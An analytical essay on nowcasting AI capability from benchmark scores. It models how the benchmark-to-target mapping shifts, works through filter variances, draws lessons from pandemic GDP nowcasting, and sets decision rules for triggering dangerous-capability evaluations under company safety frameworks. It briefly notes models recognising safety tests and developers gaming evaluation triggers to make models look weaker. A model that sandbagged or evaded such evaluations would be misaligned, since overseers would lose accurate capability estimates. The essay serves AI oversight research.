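A benchmark near its ceiling contributes little to a nowcast, and a small error in the assumed ceiling can hide real progress. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% two years later. If the nowcaster allows for guessing but assumes that 100% is achievable, the gain is 0.39 on the logistic scale, where a gain equals the change in capability multiplied by the slope. With the ceiling at 93.5% because of faulty questions, the gain is 0.83. A nowcaster who ignored the faulty questions would therefore see less than half of the gain and produce a nowcast that was too low.

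Replacing saturated tests with harder ones creates a different problem, because it lowers the published index scores of models whose abilities haven't changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the company's current Intelligence Index and 14 legacy tests, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025. Some of the current tests are newer versions of legacy ones. A nowcaster who joined the old and new versions of the index without adjustment would treat the drop as a loss of capability, and the nowcast would again be too low.

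Evaluators also redefine the target. For the January suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. It removed or updated tasks mostly because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR lists estimates on both suites for seven models, and on a straight line fitted to them, one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.26 doublings on the new one. Both a and λ have therefore changed. With the old values, the nowcast is too high for models as weak as GPT-4 and too low for the leading models.

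### What an index averages out

A common reply to these problems is that an index of many benchmarks averages them out. This is true when the shifts are unrelated. Let δ be a shift that affects every benchmark score equally and εᵢ the part specific to benchmark i, both in ECI points. If the benchmarks have equal weight, the error in the index is:

δ + average of the εᵢ

If the specific shifts are independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 6 points, their average has a standard deviation of 2 points with nine benchmarks and 1 point with 36. A common shift of 5 points still moves the average by 5 points, however many benchmarks the nowcaster adds.

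Many shifts fall between these extremes. Suppose a developer trains heavily on programming, and scores on all 12 programming benchmarks in a 36-benchmark index rise by the equivalent of 6 points without a matching rise in the target. The index then overstates the target by 2 points. Doubling the number of benchmarks doesn't reduce this error if a third of them still test programming.

| Cause | Measurements affected | Effect of adding benchmarks |
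|---|---|---|
| Isolated leaks of questions | A few benchmarks | Reduces the error |
| Training towards one subject | A group of related benchmarks | Helps only if the additions test other subjects |
| Larger computing budgets or better tools | Most benchmarks | Little |
| A new training stage | Most benchmarks | Little |
| Recognition of safety tests | The target | None |
| A new task suite | The target | None |

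Even leaks are not fully independent, because newer models train on more recent text, which is more likely to contain discussions of older public benchmarks. Leaks can therefore raise many scores in the same generation of models. Averaging scores into an index also can't remove a bias that always has the same sign, so if every benchmark has leaked a little, the index is still too high.

Ivanov's data show that averaging helps little against a common shift. The study used nine datasets in three groups whose losses correlated strongly. At a given loss, capability rose by about the same amount each year whichever group Ivanov used, because none of the datasets could measure what the models had learned after pretraining.

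## Detecting and modelling a mapping that shifts

When benchmark scores rise faster than expected, either the models have become more capable or the benchmarks have become easier for them in a way that doesn't carry over to the target. The scores can't show which. To see why, take the natural-log scale of the six-month example and add a term for the error in the mapping:

zₜ = sₜ + bₜ + eₜ

Here zₜ is the cheap reading, which the old mapping has already converted into log hours, sₜ is the log of the true horizon, bₜ is the mapping error and eₜ is noise. Now add any number cₜ to capability and subtract it from the mapping error:

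zₜ = (sₜ + cₜ) + (bₜ − cₜ) + eₜ

If all the benchmarks share the same mapping error, their readings determine only the sum sₜ + bₜ, however many benchmarks testers run.

A filter will still split an unexpected reading between capability and the mapping, but the split depends on variances that the nowcaster has assumed. If the assumed variance of monthly shocks is 0.01 for capability and 0.02 for the mapping, the filter will eventually attribute a third of any new, lasting change in the readings to capability. The nowcaster can learn from a long run of readings that the two variances add up to about 0.03, but not how large each one is.

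An evaluation breaks the tie because it measures capability without using the mapping. If its result is yₜ = sₜ + ηₜ, where ηₜ is the evaluation's own error, then:

zₜ − yₜ = bₜ + eₜ − ηₜ

Capability cancels out, leaving the mapping error plus noise. With the example's variances, the noise has a variance of 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.54, so a single comparison is too noisy to establish a shift of 0.5.

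One evaluation also covers only one date and one level of capability, so it doesn't show when the error arose or whether the intercept or the loading has changed. Suppose the reading is 0.5 too high for a new model with a true horizon of 35 hours. The mapping might add 0.5 for every new model (a changed intercept) or multiply the log of every horizon by 1.14 (a changed loading). For a small new model with a horizon of two hours, the error would be 0.5 if the intercept had changed and 0.10 if the loading had. Evaluating new models with very different horizons is therefore more informative than evaluating several at the frontier.

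### Faster progress or easier benchmarks

The acceleration in the ECI in 2024 shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for it. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year, an increase of 85% that Epoch AI rounds to 90%.

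The evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the two lines beat a single line 90% of the time on one selection criterion and about 80% on a stricter one. But the 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the ratio of the two growth rates is 1.3 to 3.1. Epoch AI did not test whether a smooth curve would fit better than a sudden break.

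One explanation is that capability itself began to grow by 15.5 points a year. Another starts from Epoch AI's estimate that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by only 40%. Capability would then have grown by 11.7 points a year, and the mapping error would have grown by the other 3.8. The explanations fit the ECI series equally well, because both imply that the index rises by 15.5 points a year.

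The horizon data do not settle the matter because estimates of their acceleration differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites METR's finding that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four, an acceleration of 75%. With that figure, the mapping error grows by 0.9 points a year instead of 3.8.

The dates are no clearer. Epoch AI puts the break in the time horizon in October 2024, six months after the break in the ECI. Taken literally, this means the ECI gained about 3.6 extra points with no matching rise in the horizon. At the old exchange rate those points are worth 0.8 doublings, so a nowcast that October would have been about 74% too high. But in the data that Epoch AI lists, only three models released between the two dates set a horizon record:

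| Model | Release | Horizon, minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 | 9–34 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 | 12–41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 30 | 14–59 |

The intervals overlap so much that we can hardly tell from these readings whether a break came in April or October. The mapping may not have shifted at all.

### Looking for signs in the readings

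The simplest test uses the innovations. If the state-space model is right, each innovation divided by its predicted standard deviation is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. A nowcaster can add up n of these values and divide by √n. If nothing has changed, the result falls outside ±1.96 5% of the time.

For the shift of 0.5 in the six-month example, the expected result after six months is about 1.5, so the test has only a 31% chance of raising an alarm. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the later surprises are smaller. The test needs no target readings, but a real jump in capability would set off the same alarm.

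The simulations in *Rosetta Stone* have the same limitation. The detection procedure tests for faster growth in estimated capability, so it would also flag benchmarks that had become easier. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did, and an eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long. The procedure raised false alarms in 14% to 54% of the simulated histories without an acceleration, depending on the noise and the length of the data.

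Innovations in the target, the differences between evaluation results and their nowcasts, are better evidence about the mapping. If the mapping is right, an evaluation is as likely to come out above the nowcast as below it, and six results in a row on the same side would happen by chance about 3% of the time. At two evaluations a year, though, that test takes three years, and a wrong assumption about the growth rate could produce the same run.

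Comparing indicators with one another can reveal a shift that affects only some of them. For two benchmarks:

z₁ₜ − z₂ₜ = b₁ₜ − b₂ₜ + e₁ₜ − e₂ₜ

Comparing one benchmark with the others also cancels capability, and it doesn't require a safety evaluation. If a benchmark shifts by 0.5 and the nowcaster compares it with the average of ten others for six months, the expected difference is 2.3 standard deviations, assuming each benchmark has independent noise with a variance of 0.25. The comparison can't detect a shift common to all the benchmarks, because that shift cancels along with capability.

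Disagreement between indicators also doesn't show which one still tracks the target. Of the four measures Epoch AI analysed, only WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. A nowcaster who had trusted it because it seemed unaffected by recent training would have missed the acceleration in METR's time horizon. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so the test may have been too weak to detect a break.

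Some disagreement between predicted and actual scores reflects a developer's usual pattern. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Comparing a new model with its developer's earlier ones helps distinguish a new shift from a long-standing specialism.

### A separate intercept for each family

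If a new kind of model has clearly arrived, the nowcaster can give it its own intercept in the target equation:

yₘ = a(family of m) + λCₘ + uₘ + eₘ

This assumes that the change is a single step, that λ stays the same and that the nowcaster knows which family each model belongs to. The last assumption is questionable. Epoch AI warns that its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean, because developers also increased reinforcement learning and inference compute over the same few months.

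A model with separate trends for the two groups, and a jump in level between them, best predicted later data on three of Epoch AI's four measures, including the ECI and the time horizon. But if the ECI and the time horizon jump by corresponding amounts, the relation between them hasn't changed, so the mapping needs no new intercept.

Estimating an intercept takes several evaluations within the new family. With the comparison noise of 0.29, a nowcaster needs about nine to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5, even if the old mapping is known exactly. If the evaluations have the more realistic variance of 0.23, the number rises to 15, and another new family may well have appeared by then.

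A compromise is to assume that the families' intercepts vary around a common average. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the first comparison for a new family gets a weight of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.29), or 46%, and the average of the older families gets the rest. Before that first comparison, uncertainty about the new family's intercept widens the nowcast's interval, as it should. But the nowcaster has seen only two or three families, too few to estimate how much their intercepts vary.

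### A mapping that drifts

When changes are gradual, or nobody knows when they happened, the loading can follow a random walk:

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + ωₜ

The six-month example can use a simpler version with a fixed loading and a drifting mapping error, bₜ. Suppose bₜ starts at zero and its monthly shock has variance 0.02. In month 1, capability has variance 0.05, so the variance of the surprise is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.32. The gain is 0.05/0.32 = 0.156, and the variance of the nowcast falls to 0.05 − 0.05²/0.32 = 0.0422.

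From month 2 the calculation also needs the covariance, c, between the errors in the two estimates. It is negative, because if the filter has overestimated capability it has probably underestimated the mapping error. With P and B for the two variances before the reading and R for the noise:

gain = (P + c) / (P + B + 2c + R)

new variance = P − (P + c)² / (P + B + 2c + R)

In month 6, P is 0.0682, B is 0.0904 and c is −0.0285. The gain is 0.0397/0.3516 = 0.113, and the new variance is 0.0637.

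| Month | Variance, trend line only | Variance, fixed mapping | Variance, drifting mapping | Reduction from that month's reading, drifting mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.0078 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.0072 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.044 | 0.049 | 0.0063 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.044 | 0.053 | 0.0056 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.0049 |
| 6 | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.064 | 0.0045 |

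Each reading helps less than the one before, because the mapping has had longer to move and an unexpected reading is therefore weaker evidence about capability. Every month adds 0.01 to the variance of capability, and by month 6 the reading removes less than half of that. Without another evaluation, the reduction would eventually settle at 0.0033 a month, so the variance would keep growing by 0.0067 a month. With a fixed mapping, the variance levels off at 0.045.

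With the same six readings as before, the nowcast for month 6 is 33.4 hours, with a 95% interval from 20 to 55 hours. A filter with a fixed mapping would give a variance of 0.045, but its true variance would be 0.074. Allowing for drift therefore makes the nowcast somewhat more accurate and brings its stated uncertainty much closer to the true uncertainty.

Letting the mapping vary over time also reduces the error from the sudden shift of 0.5. After six months, the nowcast is 26% too high instead of 41%. But the model responds more slowly to real progress. If capability itself had jumped by 0.5, the estimate would be 0.27 too low, compared with 0.16 with a fixed mapping.

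An evaluation at the end of month 6, with a variance of 0.04, cuts the variance of capability from 0.064 to 0.025. The variance of the mapping error falls only from 0.080 to 0.067, because the benchmark scores are so noisy. The mapping is therefore still uncertain when the second six months begin, and the first new score reduces the variance of capability by only 0.0013. By month 12 that variance is 0.071, compared with 0.089 for a trend line through the two evaluations alone. The benchmark scores remove 36% of the trend line's variance at month 6, before the evaluation, but only 20% at month 12.

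The variance of 0.02 is an assumption, and checking it would take years. Over six months, the change in the mapping error has a variance of 0.12, while the noise in the difference between two comparisons has a variance of 0.58. The first variance grows to match the second only after about two and a half years. Detecting a drifting loading takes even more evidence, because the nowcaster needs evaluations at several capability levels to distinguish it from a drifting intercept. With two evaluations a year, it is more practical to try several variances and report how much the nowcast changes.

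### Regimes and outliers

A regime-switching model assumes that the mapping jumps between a few fixed versions and calculates the probability that each one applies. Suppose a nowcaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the mapping has shifted by 0.5. One comparison that comes out at exactly 0.5 raises that probability only to 15%. Five independent comparisons that average 0.5 raise it to 49%, and ten raise it to 89%.

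That calculation assumes the size of the shift is known. Normally the nowcaster has to estimate it from earlier regimes, and a new training method may create a regime unlike any of them. *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2020) makes a similar point about changes in the size of economic shocks. If volatility has only changed by a factor of two or three from month to month, a regime-switching model fitted to that history will handle a far larger change poorly.

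Fat-tailed errors deal with a different problem, the isolated wild reading. The usual choice is a Student-t distribution, which makes extreme values more common than a normal distribution does. Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella (2023), in *Advances in Nowcasting Economic Activity*, show how this changes the gain. In a simplified version of their formula, the filter multiplies the noise variance R by:

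ψ = (v²/R + ν) / (ν + 1)

Here v is the surprise, and lower values of ν give fatter tails. With ν = 3 and the variances from month 1 of the original example, a surprise of 0.5 gives ψ = 1 and raises the nowcast by 0.083. A surprise four times as large, 2.0, gives ψ = 4.75, which cuts the gain from 0.167 to 0.040, so the nowcast rises by almost the same amount, 0.081.

A fat-tailed filter needs no target readings, because the benchmark scores are enough to estimate ν. It helps when one benchmark has leaked or a tester has made a mistake. It does not correct the lasting shift of 0.5, which looks like an ordinary surprise every month and so gets full weight. If a very large surprise is real, the filter will wrongly discount it.

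### What economists learned in the pandemic

In 2020 the relation between monthly indicators and GDP changed abruptly. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues describe how the recession hit services, which usually vary little over the business cycle, and how government income support caused series that normally move together to diverge. The size of the changes was also a problem. American unemployment rose by about 10 percentage points in April 2020, roughly a hundred times its typical monthly change.

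The Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing a weekly nowcast of GDP growth in April 2016. Its economists suspended it in September 2021 because, they wrote on their blog, Liberty Street Economics, the volatile data posed "significant challenges to the model". They relaunched it on 8 September 2023 and were still publishing it in August 2026.

The new version, which Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) describe in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, has four main additions:

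- a long-run growth trend that follows a random walk
- shocks whose volatility changes over time
- occasional outliers, which multiply a shock by between 2 and 5
- an extra factor that is active only from March to September 2020.

The loadings are still constant, as they are in Antolin-Diaz and colleagues' model. When an indicator stops moving with the rest, these models treat it as noisier and give it less weight, rather than estimating a new relation from a handful of quarters. This seems sensible for AI as well.

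Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed the nowcasts that the new version would have produced in 2020. In early May, after the employment figures for April, the nowcast for the second quarter fell to −143% at an annual rate, which is impossible, since output can't fall by more than 100%. It had recovered to −36.4% by the final nowcast, against a first official figure of −32.9%. For the third quarter, the final nowcast was 24.9% and the official figure was 33.1%. The 68% band was only 2.7 points wide, so the official figure was about six times as far from the nowcast as the edge of the band was. The reconstruction also relied on hindsight, because nobody knew in April 2020 that the extra factor should end in September.

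Although the model was designed to handle the pandemic, it was much less accurate afterwards than before. The average squared error of the final nowcasts was 1.3 from 2006 to 2019 and 7.7 from the end of 2020 to early 2023, or typical errors of 1.1 and 2.8 percentage points. The later period has only ten quarters, and one large miss in early 2022 accounts for over a third of that period's total squared error.

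Most of the evidence that richer models help comes from calmer periods. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues compared their model with three others on US data up to 2019, using only the figures available on each date.

| Model | Typical error, middle of the quarter | Typical error, just before the first GDP release |
|---|---|---|
| Basic factor model | 2.09 | 1.96 |
| With changing trend and volatility | 2.03 | 1.79 |
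| New York Fed's original model | 1.98 | 1.60 |
| With changing trend and volatility, outliers, and leads and lags | 1.66 | 1.48 |

Allowing the trend and volatility to change barely improved the mid-quarter nowcast on its own. Most of the gain came from modelling outliers and letting some indicators lead or lag the economy, although the table doesn't separate their effects. In 2020 the full model followed the collapse and the rebound without manual corrections, but its mid-quarter nowcasts understated both.

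Lenza and Primiceri's solution is simpler, because everyone knew when the disruption started. They multiplied the standard deviation of the shocks in March, April and May 2020 by factors estimated from the data, about 17, 70 and 20. April 2020 therefore gets about 1/4,900 of the weight of an ordinary month. Treating those months as normal data gave explosive, meaningless results. Leaving them out gave reasonable parameters, but the 2020 paper says that this "vastly underestimates uncertainty". The published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), says only that it may do so.

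Leaving out the crisis months can be enough for a point forecast. *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2024) made only this change to a model from 2015. Its forecasts were poor in the second quarter of 2020 but then matched the median professional forecaster's.

*Nowcasting 'True' Monthly US GDP During the Pandemic* (Koop, McIntyre and colleagues, 2021) compares how 12 approaches performed in 2020. They combined normal, fat-tailed or outlier-prone errors with fixed or changing volatility, and either updated the parameters or froze them at their 2019 values. The original model, with normal errors and fixed volatility, gave point nowcasts at least as good as any of the others. The more elaborate versions mainly widened the intervals. Koop and colleagues suggest that the original did well because it responded strongly to extreme data. The extreme data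 in 2020 were real, so discounting them was a mistake. The comparison covers only four quarters, but it is a reason not to assume that a sudden jump in AI benchmark scores must be an artefact.

Lenza and Primiceri's use of a known date could also work for AI when a developer announces a new training method. The nowcaster can add a one-off variance to the mapping error at that date, without guessing the direction of the change. If that variance is 0.25 in month 1 of the example, and the mapping doesn't drift afterwards, the nowcast's variance after six months is 0.079. The benchmark scores then remove only about a fifth of the trend line's variance. Economists could check their errors more often, because a new GDP figure came out every quarter.

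## Deciding when to run the next costly evaluation

A nowcast can help evaluators decide which model to test next, and when. Let C be the cost of an evaluation, including any delay to a release. Let L be the expected loss if a model has crossed a danger threshold and nobody finds out until the next scheduled evaluation. If the nowcast gives a probability p that the model has crossed the threshold, evaluating now avoids an expected loss of pL. It is worth the cost when:

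p > C / L

This assumes that the evaluation detects every crossing and that someone acts on the result. If it detects only a share d of crossings, the condition becomes p > C/(dL). Nobody can estimate L precisely, but for a serious danger the ratio is small under any reasonable estimate. With d = 1, an evaluation that costs $300,000 and guards against a loss of $100 million is worth running when the probability is above 0.3%.

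### A worked trigger date

We can take the probabilities from the six-month example. Suppose the danger threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours, about one working week, and the trigger probability is 0.3%. The cases in the table use the same benchmark readings and differ only in uncertainty. The drifting mapping has a monthly variance of 0.02, and the noisier first evaluation has a variance of 0.23 instead of 0.04.

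| Month | Fixed mapping | Drifting mapping | Drifting mapping, noisier first evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 7.7% | 15% |

With a fixed mapping, the rule triggers an evaluation in month 5. Including uncertainty about the mapping moves the date to month 4, and a realistic first evaluation moves it to month 3. The nowcast hardly changes across the three columns and is about 22 hours in month 4 in each, so the earlier dates come from the wider intervals.

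Probabilities this small depend heavily on the assumption of normal errors, so the exact month is unreliable. A more robust rule would be to run the evaluation once the nowcast reaches half the danger threshold, which is roughly where the 0.3% trigger falls in this example. Both versions of the rule slightly understate the evaluation's value, because its result also improves the mapping used in later nowcasts.

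### A second trigger for new kinds of model

Evaluators should also test any model that uses a new training method or starts a new family, whatever its scores. In month 2 of the example, the nowcast is 14 hours and the probability of a crossing is practically zero. Suppose a developer then releases a model trained in a new way, which adds about 37% uncertainty to its estimated horizon. That alone raises the probability to 0.3%. Past changes, such as the one from GPT-4o to o3, have been much larger.

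So the first rule would often call for the evaluation anyway, if the nowcaster chose the right variance. A separate trigger avoids having to guess that variance, and the evaluation gives the nowcaster a first reading for the new family's intercept. "New" is hard to define because developers adjust their training all the time. A new base model or a new stage of training would be a workable minimum, but outsiders can't always see either, so the trigger depends on what developers disclose.

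### Why a low nowcast is weak evidence of safety

A nowcast that is too high leads to one unnecessary or early evaluation. If every benchmark reading in the example were too high by 0.5, evaluators following the fixed-mapping rule would run the evaluation in month 3 instead of month 5. If every reading were too low by 0.5, because the benchmarks did not measure some new ability, they would wait until month 6. With a correct mapping, the probability in month 5 would already have been 7.6%, so by waiting they would have accepted an expected loss of $7.6 million to postpone spending $300,000.

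Postponing an evaluation because the nowcast is low also assumes that warning signs appear first in the frequent benchmarks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines a similar assumption in company safety frameworks, that less dangerous "precursor" capabilities will appear early enough for evaluators to notice them. But dangerous capabilities may follow their precursors in less time than the interval between evaluations, or a single advance may produce both at once.

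Even a costly evaluation establishes only the minimum a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in a security benchmark. With a better software setup, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains a possible case of an index missing a jump in capability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that an unreleased "Model 2" was only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the AECI, or about a month of progress. On a test of substituting for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it many general skills. But some of the gap may be noise, because the older Mythos Preview also outscored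 Mythos 5 on this test, with 54.8%.

None of this makes a low nowcast worthless, since cheap scores have predicted agent performance fairly well in backtests. But a nowcast can't reduce the probability of a crossing below the risk that the mapping has failed:

p = (1 − m) × p₁ + m × p₂

The probability of a crossing is p = (1 − m)p₁ + mp₂, where m is the probability that the mapping has broken, p₁ is the probability of a crossing if the mapping still holds, and p₂ is the probability if it has broken. If m is 5% and p₂ is 10%, then p is at least 0.5%, however low the benchmark scores are. If evaluators run the test whenever p exceeds 0.3%, they would have to test every release.

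### Screening with a limited budget

Testing every release isn't realistic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Doing the same at four companies three times a year would occupy about seven people full time. The expense is modest for the industry, but few people have the necessary skills and access.

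Testing more often can also lower the quality of each evaluation. Anthropic's original policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024 Anthropic reported finishing one round three days late so that its teams could better draw out the models' abilities, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

Some screening is therefore unavoidable, and a nowcast is a reasonable way to decide which models to evaluate first. Evaluators with a fixed budget can start with the models for which pdL/C is highest. This requires only that the relative probabilities be about right. Evaluators should also test a few randomly chosen models with low nowcasts, because otherwise they can't find out what the screen misses.

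Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how testing effort affects detection. They place dangers on a single scale of severity, y, and define a test sensitivity r(y), which is high where evaluators have many good tests. Tests for dangers beyond a model's true level always fail, and the evaluators' estimate is the most severe danger that they detect. If the true level is y and the danger threshold is y*, the probability of detecting the crossing is:

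1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y

Suppose severity increases by one unit with each doubling of the time horizon, and sensitivity is 1 throughout. A model half a doubling past the threshold has a 39% chance of being detected, and one that is two doublings past has an 86% chance. The average lag before detection is one doubling, or 3.6 months at METR's latest rate. A sensitivity of 2 would halve that lag.

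The same formula gives d in the decision rule. If p is 20% before an evaluation that has a 39% chance of detecting a crossing, a clean result lowers p only to 13%, compared with about 3% if the chance of detection is 86%.

Bova and colleagues recommend splitting investment between tests near the current frontier, which track progress steadily, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit how late a detection can be. Their model is theoretical, and they acknowledge that sensitivity would be hard to measure in practice.

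Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulates what happens when the money runs short. In METR's data, the cost of running a model on a task roughly doubles when the human time doubles. If b and u are the base-2 logarithms of the shortest and longest task times, and the tasks are spread evenly between them, the total cost is proportional to:

2ᵘ − 2ᵇ

Most of the money goes on the longest tasks, so halving the budget removes only about one doubling of task length from the top of the range. A full evaluation in the simulation covers tasks from a 90% to a 10% success rate, which is about 7.3 doublings if β in METR's curve is 0.6. With a tenth of the budget, evaluators could still test tasks slightly longer than the 50% horizon.

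Bova set a danger threshold of 2²⁰ seconds, about two weeks, and compared two ways of scoring the results. METR's logistic curve still detected crossings on time under tight budgets. A weighted sum of success rates, similar to the commonly reported share of tasks solved, detected them late or not at all, because dropping the hardest tasks lowers the highest score a model can get.

This is a good argument for fitting a curve, but the simulation generates its results from logistic curves, so it can't show what happens if results on longer tasks don't follow that shape. It also counts the cost of running the models but not the cost of the human baselines.

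### Triggers in company frameworks

The first safety frameworks tied evaluations to computation and elapsed time. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a three-month interval between evaluations and a safety buffer meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for an evaluation at every doubling of effective compute. These rules were easy to apply while capability rose smoothly with scale, but a trigger based on computation can miss gains from better training methods.

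Anthropic also wrote in 2024 that its techniques couldn't predict with confidence how capabilities would change across the buffer, and that "in the future, quantitative predictions may become necessary". A nowcast with a stated error would partly meet that need.

By 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind were relying more on tests that take less effort to run. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses automated evaluations with indicator thresholds, and more thorough "deep dives" can follow. Google DeepMind's framework sets alert thresholds on early-warning evaluations, intended to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Both approaches are forms of screening, but neither defines the trigger as a probability.

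Anthropic now reports on risk on a schedule and in response to certain events. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) requires a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of what has changed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significant new risks, a category that includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The policy gives no number for "significantly more capable", so these triggers depend on the company's judgement. Anthropic refined the rules for such updates in May, and the latest version it lists is 3.4, in force since 8 July.

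### The capability index and the doubling threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does include a number, a doubling of the rate of progress. In April 2026 the company used the AECI to look for such an acceleration in Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which summarizes the relevant part of the model's system card, reports that Anthropic fitted two straight lines to AECI scores over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

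| Model at which the line bends | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Whether the ratio is above or below 2 depends on which bend is chosen. The highest figure is the least reliable, because it depends mostly on the difference between two models released two months apart. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research, which doesn't count towards the threshold.

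Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the report's private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

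Bot Mutiny reports that METR's later estimate from the AECI was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the error is roughly normal in logarithms, the probability that the true ratio exceeds 2 is nearly 40%. Under the decision rule, a probability that high would have justified a costly investigation long before the central estimate reached 2. The difference between 1.97 and 2 therefore matters little for deciding whether to investigate, though it matters more for deciding whether the company must adopt expensive safeguards.

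On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because it applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. Anthropic warned in the filing that much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", and it had already admitted that it once recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. A benchmark index has the same delay because it measures the results of research already done. In May METR had recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, but Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's November assessment, so outsiders can't check the expectation behind the decision.

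### Gaming the trigger and testing independently

A published trigger, like the proposed limit on pretraining loss, gives developers a reason to make a model look weaker than it is. A company could try to avoid a costly evaluation without changing the model, by testing with weaker tools, leaving out the hardest benchmarks or choosing a convenient analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's own alternative analyses of the AECI gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company free to choose among them could report a figure above or below 2.

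Companies can also change the trigger. thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will modify the threshold or find another way around it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes new definitions of the thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold can improve it, and Anthropic's revision isn't evidence of evasion, but revisions make a trigger less binding.

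An independent tester can remove much of this discretion by running the frequent benchmarks itself, keeping some questions private and using the same software for every company. This doesn't stop developers from training towards the benchmarks. It also doesn't guarantee access to unreleased models, although METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study that included the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

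The terms of access also matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers worked only from its internal report, so they could criticise the report's reasoning but not test the models.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. thezvi notes that the trust did not request one for the August report. Without such a request,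 no outside review is compulsory until Anthropic judges that a model has crossed the threshold. An evaluator with the right to choose the model and the date could act on a high nowcast without waiting for that judgment.
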